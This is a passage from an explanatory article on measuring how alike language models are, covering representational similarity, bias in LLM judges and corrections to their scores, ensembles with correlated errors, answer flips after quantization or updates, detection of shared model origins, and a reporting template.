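| --- | --- | --- |
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how neurons are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

RSA and CKA are insensitive partly by design, because both ignore rotations. A rotation can turn specialised neurons into neurons that each respond to several digits, without changing the distances between inputs. The difference in behaviour is also small, and the extra objective may have caused it in some other way. The critique matters more for claims that two models use the same neurons or circuits than for claims about which inputs they represent as similar.

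Matching representations also don't determine how models will change with further training. The update to a weight in the final layer is the product of an activation and an error, so the same activations can lead to unrelated updates if the right answers differ. Sweeney (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of Updates* with prompts that produced identical activations but required different answer words. Activation similarity identified the best source of training data 20% of the time, no better than chance. A method that also used the errors identified it 66.7% of the time.

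### Measuring both and intervening

An evaluator who wants to claim that two models are alike inside and behave alike for that reason can proceed as follows:

1. **Use the same items for both measurements.** Record each model's answers, and its activations as it reads those items. Similarity on encyclopedia text may not carry over to mathematics problems.
2. **Score behaviour and representations separately.** Use an agreement measure that allows for accuracy, and a calibrated representational score. Add untrained networks of the same design as a second baseline.
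3. **Compare like with like.** Repeat the analysis within each benchmark and level of difficulty, with the same number of items in every group.
4. **Control for other explanations.** Across many pairs of models, test whether representational similarity predicts agreement after accounting for average accuracy, the accuracy gap and model family. Include an effect for each model, as Potter and colleagues did, because pairs that share a model aren't independent.
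5. **Intervene.** Remove the shared information from one model, or replace it with the other model's, and check whether the answers change as predicted. Compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size, and confirm that the model still gives well-formed answers.

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) gives a method for carrying out the last step between two models. The method learns a rotation for each model that separates the activity affecting its behaviour from the rest. It then moves only that part from one model to the other and checks whether the receiving model behaves as if it had been given the other's input. The swap has to work in both directions.

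Grant tried this on small networks trained to count objects in a sequence. The hidden states of a recurrent network and a transformer seemed more alike when measured by CKA and RSA than when tested by swaps. The recurrent network carries a running count from step to step, while the transformer recomputes it each time, so giving the transformer the recurrent network's count at one step has little effect on its answer.

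## Using the comparisons to make decisions

Moving activations between models can help explain why they behave alike, but most decisions about which model to use depend only on their answers. A leaderboard gives each model's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a grader will favour some of the models it grades, whether a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, or which answers an upgrade will change.

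### Choosing a judge

Grading open-ended answers by hand is slow, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They chose 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that also make sense without answer options, and gave them to 39 models with and without the options. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each of nine judges. The judges then marked the open-ended answers right or wrong without an answer key.

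All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble the judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were 0.35 to 0.65, so similarity accounted for 12–42% of the variation in scores that accuracy left unexplained. For example, Qwen2.5 72B scored its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B at 71% and Llama 3.1 70B at 67%, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

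The control for accuracy is imperfect because it uses multiple-choice accuracy, which may understate how well some models answer open-ended questions. The results are also correlational, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Kim and colleagues studied a simpler kind of judge, whose own multiple-choice answers served as the answer key. Such a judge marks an answer right whenever it matches its own:

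judged accuracy = share both get right + share with the same wrong answer

In the earlier example, two models each score 80% on 1,000 questions and are both right on 750. If one judges the other and they share 50 wrong answers, the judged accuracy is 80%, which happens to be correct. If they share 120, it is 87%. The same judge would give a perfect model only 80%, because it would mark that model wrong on every question the judge itself got wrong.

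Kim and colleagues found that judges on real leaderboards overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own developer, and underrated more accurate ones. Such judges are therefore least useful for ranking models that may be better than they are.

Some leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking to avoid favouritism, but the judge can still favour models that make the same mistakes it does. Models from different developers can also make similar mistakes, so an evaluator should measure the judge's similarity to every candidate. The best judge is accurate and about equally similar to all the candidates.

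### Correcting a judge's scores

An evaluator can estimate a judge's errors by having people label a random sample of the answers. Two rates matter: sensitivity, the share of right answers that the judge marks right, and specificity, the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use them to correct the score:

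corrected accuracy = (judge's score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge marks 720 of 1,000 answers right. People label 200 other answers from the same model and find 140 right and 60 wrong. The judge marks 126 of the 140 and 18 of the 60 as right, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%. The corrected accuracy is (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 70%.

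*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler correction, which subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled answers. Here the judge marked 144 answers right when 140 were, so its average error is 2 percentage points. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when it is less reliable.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's score without correction | 72% | 69–75% |
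| Sensitivity and specificity | 70% | 60–79% |
| Subtracting the average error | 70% | 64–76% |
| PPI++ | 70% | 65–75% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 70% | 64–76% |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong number. With 10,000 judged answers, the interval would run from 71% to 73% and exclude the true value. The table also shows that this judge adds little to the human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, subtracting the average error would give an interval of about 66–74%.

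Unlike the others, the first correction still works if the labelled sample contains a different share of right answers from the main set, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Labelling one model's answers and using the same two rates for every model would therefore work only if those rates don't differ between models.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make a wrong comparison worse. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49.

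This happened because the judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. The usual measure of this ability is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for a judge that marks right and wrong answers "right" equally often. It was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies any mismatch between the models. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

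A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked Gemma 3 behind Qwen, even though both Gemma models came from the same developer. Judges therefore favour related models only on average, and this tendency doesn't predict which way a particular judge will err.

Evaluators should label answers from every model they compare. With very small samples, these corrections can perform worse than using the labels alone. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) needs at least 15 labels to run, but that is far too few to distinguish two close models.

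### Combining models

Averaging several models' estimates cancels only the part of their errors that they don't share. If M models have errors with the same variance, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the average contains M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, all divided by M². Therefore

variance of the average = variance of one model × [1/M + (1 − 1/M)ρ]

Averaging the answers of five models would reduce the error variance by 80% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.6 between errors, the reduction is 32%, and adding more models can't raise it above 40%.

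Votes have a similar limit. Suppose several models each answer 80% of two-option questions correctly. On a random half of the questions, they all succeed or fail together, and on the rest their errors are independent. The correlation between any two models' errors is then 0.5.

| Models voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, half shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
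| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 89.8% |

In the last column, accuracy can't exceed 90% however many models vote.

The correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how accurate their majority vote will be. If three models are each 80% accurate and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, their majority vote can be right anywhere from 72% to 88% of the time. The vote is most accurate when all three tend to fail together, because many of their failures then fall on the same few questions. It is least accurate when exactly two tend to fail at once, because two wrong votes outvote the third model. An evaluator who has the answers to each question should therefore calculate the vote's accuracy directly and compare it with the best single model's.

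A slightly altered copy of a model is a particularly poor check on the model's answers. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested whether small models were more likely to be wrong when a lower-precision copy gave a different answer. On four benchmarks, this disagreement predicted errors no better than the original model's uncertainty did.

### Training on another model's labels

Differences between models can also help when one learns from another. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model, an effect researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. Goel and colleagues tested whether the gain depends on how similar the two models are. They paired four weak models of 1–3 billion parameters with three stronger ones of 7–9 billion, on 15 language tasks. The weak models first learned each task from correct labels, then labelled new examples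 for the strong models.

| Model | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak model, after learning the task | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on the weak model's labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The strong models gained more on tasks where their answers had differed more from the weak model's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy. Most of the original correlation therefore reflects how much more accurate the weak model was on the task.

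Goel and colleagues suggest that the strong model picks up knowledge it lacked. To test this, they looked at questions that the weak model got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. When trained on the weak model's labels instead, the strong model answered 42.2% of these questions correctly. Some of that may be chance, since two training runs on the same labels would also differ on some questions. Retraining the strong model on correct labels and counting how many of these questions it then got right would show how much of the 42.2% is due to chance.

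### When many firms use similar models

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to see what happens to applicants when employers' models agree. They had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest.

If 20 firms each chose 25% of applicants at random to interview, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When the 20 firms used different language models, the share was around 20%. If they all used the same model, it would be 75%.

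Some of these exclusions are correct, because even 20 perfect recruiters would all choose the same top quarter and reject the other 75%. The simulation shows that using different models doesn't give applicants 20 independent chances, but it doesn't show how many suitable applicants the models rejected.

Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation in which each firm hired one person and applicants could choose among offers. The applicants whom people rated highest were most likely to find jobs when firms used the latest model from each of five companies. These models were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate, so accuracy mattered more than variety in this case. Agreement between firms also helped the applicants who were hired. When all firms used one model, the applicants it rated highest received several offers and could take the job they liked most.

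### Replacing a model

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, most commonly by quantization, which stores the model's parameters with fewer bits. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with the originals and counted flips, answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On seven benchmarks, six quantization methods changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

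*Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) points out that the flip rate adds the share of answers that go from right to wrong and the share that go from wrong to right, while the accuracy difference subtracts one from the other. If 5% of answers go from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 1 point but 9% of answers flip. The flip rate is also one minus the observed overlap used in error consistency. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) derive how much models with equal scores can differ. Two models with 60% accuracy could both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of questions, so the flip rate between them could be anywhere from 80% to zero.

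Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel, even though a right answer can change to any of several wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues explain that models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of their wrong answers. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

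Suppose such a model starts with 650 right answers out of 1,000. About 32 of them become wrong, and 46 of its wrong answers change. If 40% of those 46 become right, the model gains 18 right answers, so accuracy falls by about 1.4 points while 5% of answers flip between right and wrong.

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) links flips, which are changes in the most likely next token, to changes in probabilities, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The best predictor was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, changing 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gives a total variation of 0.1. The share of positions in a text with a flip was about equal to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. This result concerns single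 tokens, and a changed token in the middle of an explanation does not necessarily change the final answer.

Updates also cause flips, even when the new model is more accurate on average. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates within families of 7–9 billion parameter models. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On a set of programming problems, the old models each solved between 43 and 125, and the new models failed 10 to 17 of the problems their predecessors had solved.

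Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that would identify the broken answers. On MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence was lower for a broken answer than for an unbroken one 82–85% of the time. But a company usually doesn't know which of the old answers were right. On all questions together, the figure fell to 59–63%, because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong. No other signal worked for every task and update.

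Updating a judge can change the results of an evaluation even if the models under test stay the same. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models rate how relevant passages were to search queries, using fixed prompts. With the simpler of two prompts, these updates turned correct ratings into incorrect ones:

| Update | Share of all ratings that went from right to wrong |
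| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% |

The middle update improved overall accuracy. The paper describes the figures for undone correct ratings as shares of the earlier correct ratings, but they match the accuracy results only if they are shares of all ratings. On that reading, the last update undid nearly half of the correct ratings. With a more structured prompt, the correct ratings it undid made up only 11.5% of all ratings, and accuracy rose slightly. An evaluator should therefore test the new judge with the prompt it will use.

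A flip rate needs a baseline, because answers also vary when the model hasn't changed. Model B from the earlier example, which is right 60% of the time on every question, would flip on 48% of questions between two runs. Yu and colleagues repeated some of their runs and found that overall scores barely moved, but this doesn't show how many individual ratings changed. Even at temperature zero, answers can change when the model is restarted, the software that runs it is changed or questions are processed in different batches. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study that counted only the flips beyond those caused by such changes.

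A second baseline allows for lost accuracy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), which studies flips caused by reordering the options, replaces a random share of the original model's answers with guesses until its accuracy matches the compressed model's. The same idea works for flips between versions. On four-option questions,

share replaced = (old accuracy − new accuracy) / (old accuracy − 0.25)

If random guessing on some four-option questions lowered a model's accuracy from 80% to 77%, the model would be guessing on about 5.5% of the questions, and about 3.5% of its answers would flip between right and wrong. If 9% flipped, the loss of accuracy would account for less than half of the flips.

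Whether to switch models depends on which answers changed. A company that replaces a chatbot's model may accept many changed answers for a small gain in accuracy. If other software relies on particular answers, the company should list the answers that went from right to wrong and have someone check the most serious ones.

### Detecting a shared origin

Two models may make the same mistakes because one developer copied, licensed or adapted the other's model. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both got about 3,100 of the same questions wrong, and they chose different wrong options on only about four. Tempting wrong options can't plausibly explain this much agreement. Even if one option attracted 90% of the wrong answers to every question, two unrelated models would differ on more than 500 of those questions.

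The match still doesn't prove copying. Both companies could have built on the same model under a licence or trained on answers from the same third model, or their leaderboard results could have been mislabelled. The answers also don't show which model came first.

*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) proposes using questions about social bias to screen models for shared origins. The study compared 30 models on more than a million prompts, using measures that included the models' choices and how often they declined to choose. A pair of models with suspiciously similar profiles would deserve a closer look.

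Their own results suggest two ways such a test could go wrong. Many models were converging on declining to answer, so unrelated models could come to look alike. Instruction tuning also changed how often models declined while leaving their internal representations largely the same, so a tuned model could look different from the one it came from. Comparing representations might show that those two models are related, but only if both models' weights are available.

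How far to trust a flag depends on the test's error rates. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pairs share an origin, and a test catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of unrelated pairs. It will flag 95 related pairs and 198 unrelated ones, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. An evaluator can estimate the error rates by setting a threshold on some pairs whose history is known and checking it on other such pairs. The unrelated pairs should be as accurate as the suspected pair, because accurate models tend to share more errors even when they are unrelated.

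Shared mistakes are most informative when they are unusual. If two models choose the same wrong option, the match means little when 70% of the other models that miss the question also choose it, but it is much stronger evidence of a common source when only 5% do. A long series of these rare matches is hard to explain any other way. Identifying the source requires other evidence, such as training records or the developers' account.

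### A reporting template

Readers can check a comparison only if the report gives enough detail to repeat it. The right-hand column shows the template filled in for a company deciding whether a second model can check the first. It uses the earlier example with 120 identical wrong answers.

| What to report | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Decision and claim | Use the second model as a checker if it catches most of the first one's errors |
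| Models | Exact versions, dates, and whether access was through an app or API |
| Items | 1,000 four-option questions from the company's own work, with the rule for choosing them |
| Sampling settings | Prompt, temperature if adjustable, reasoning level, web search, and number of answers per question |
| Item-level answers | A file of every answer, plus the counts: 750 both right, 50 and 50 only one right, 150 both wrong, 120 identical wrong answers |
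| Measure | Share of the first model's failures that the second also misses: 75% |
| Null model | Unrelated failures, which would give 20% |
| Interval | 69–81%, from resampling the questions |
| Controls | Results by difficulty, variation between repeated runs, and an expert check of the answer key |

The company should look for a different checker because the second model, although 80% accurate, would miss three-quarters of the first model's errors.

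If a judge marked the answers, the report should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, the number of human labels and the correction method. Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim when the judge is unreliable or grades one model much better than another, and warns against choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.
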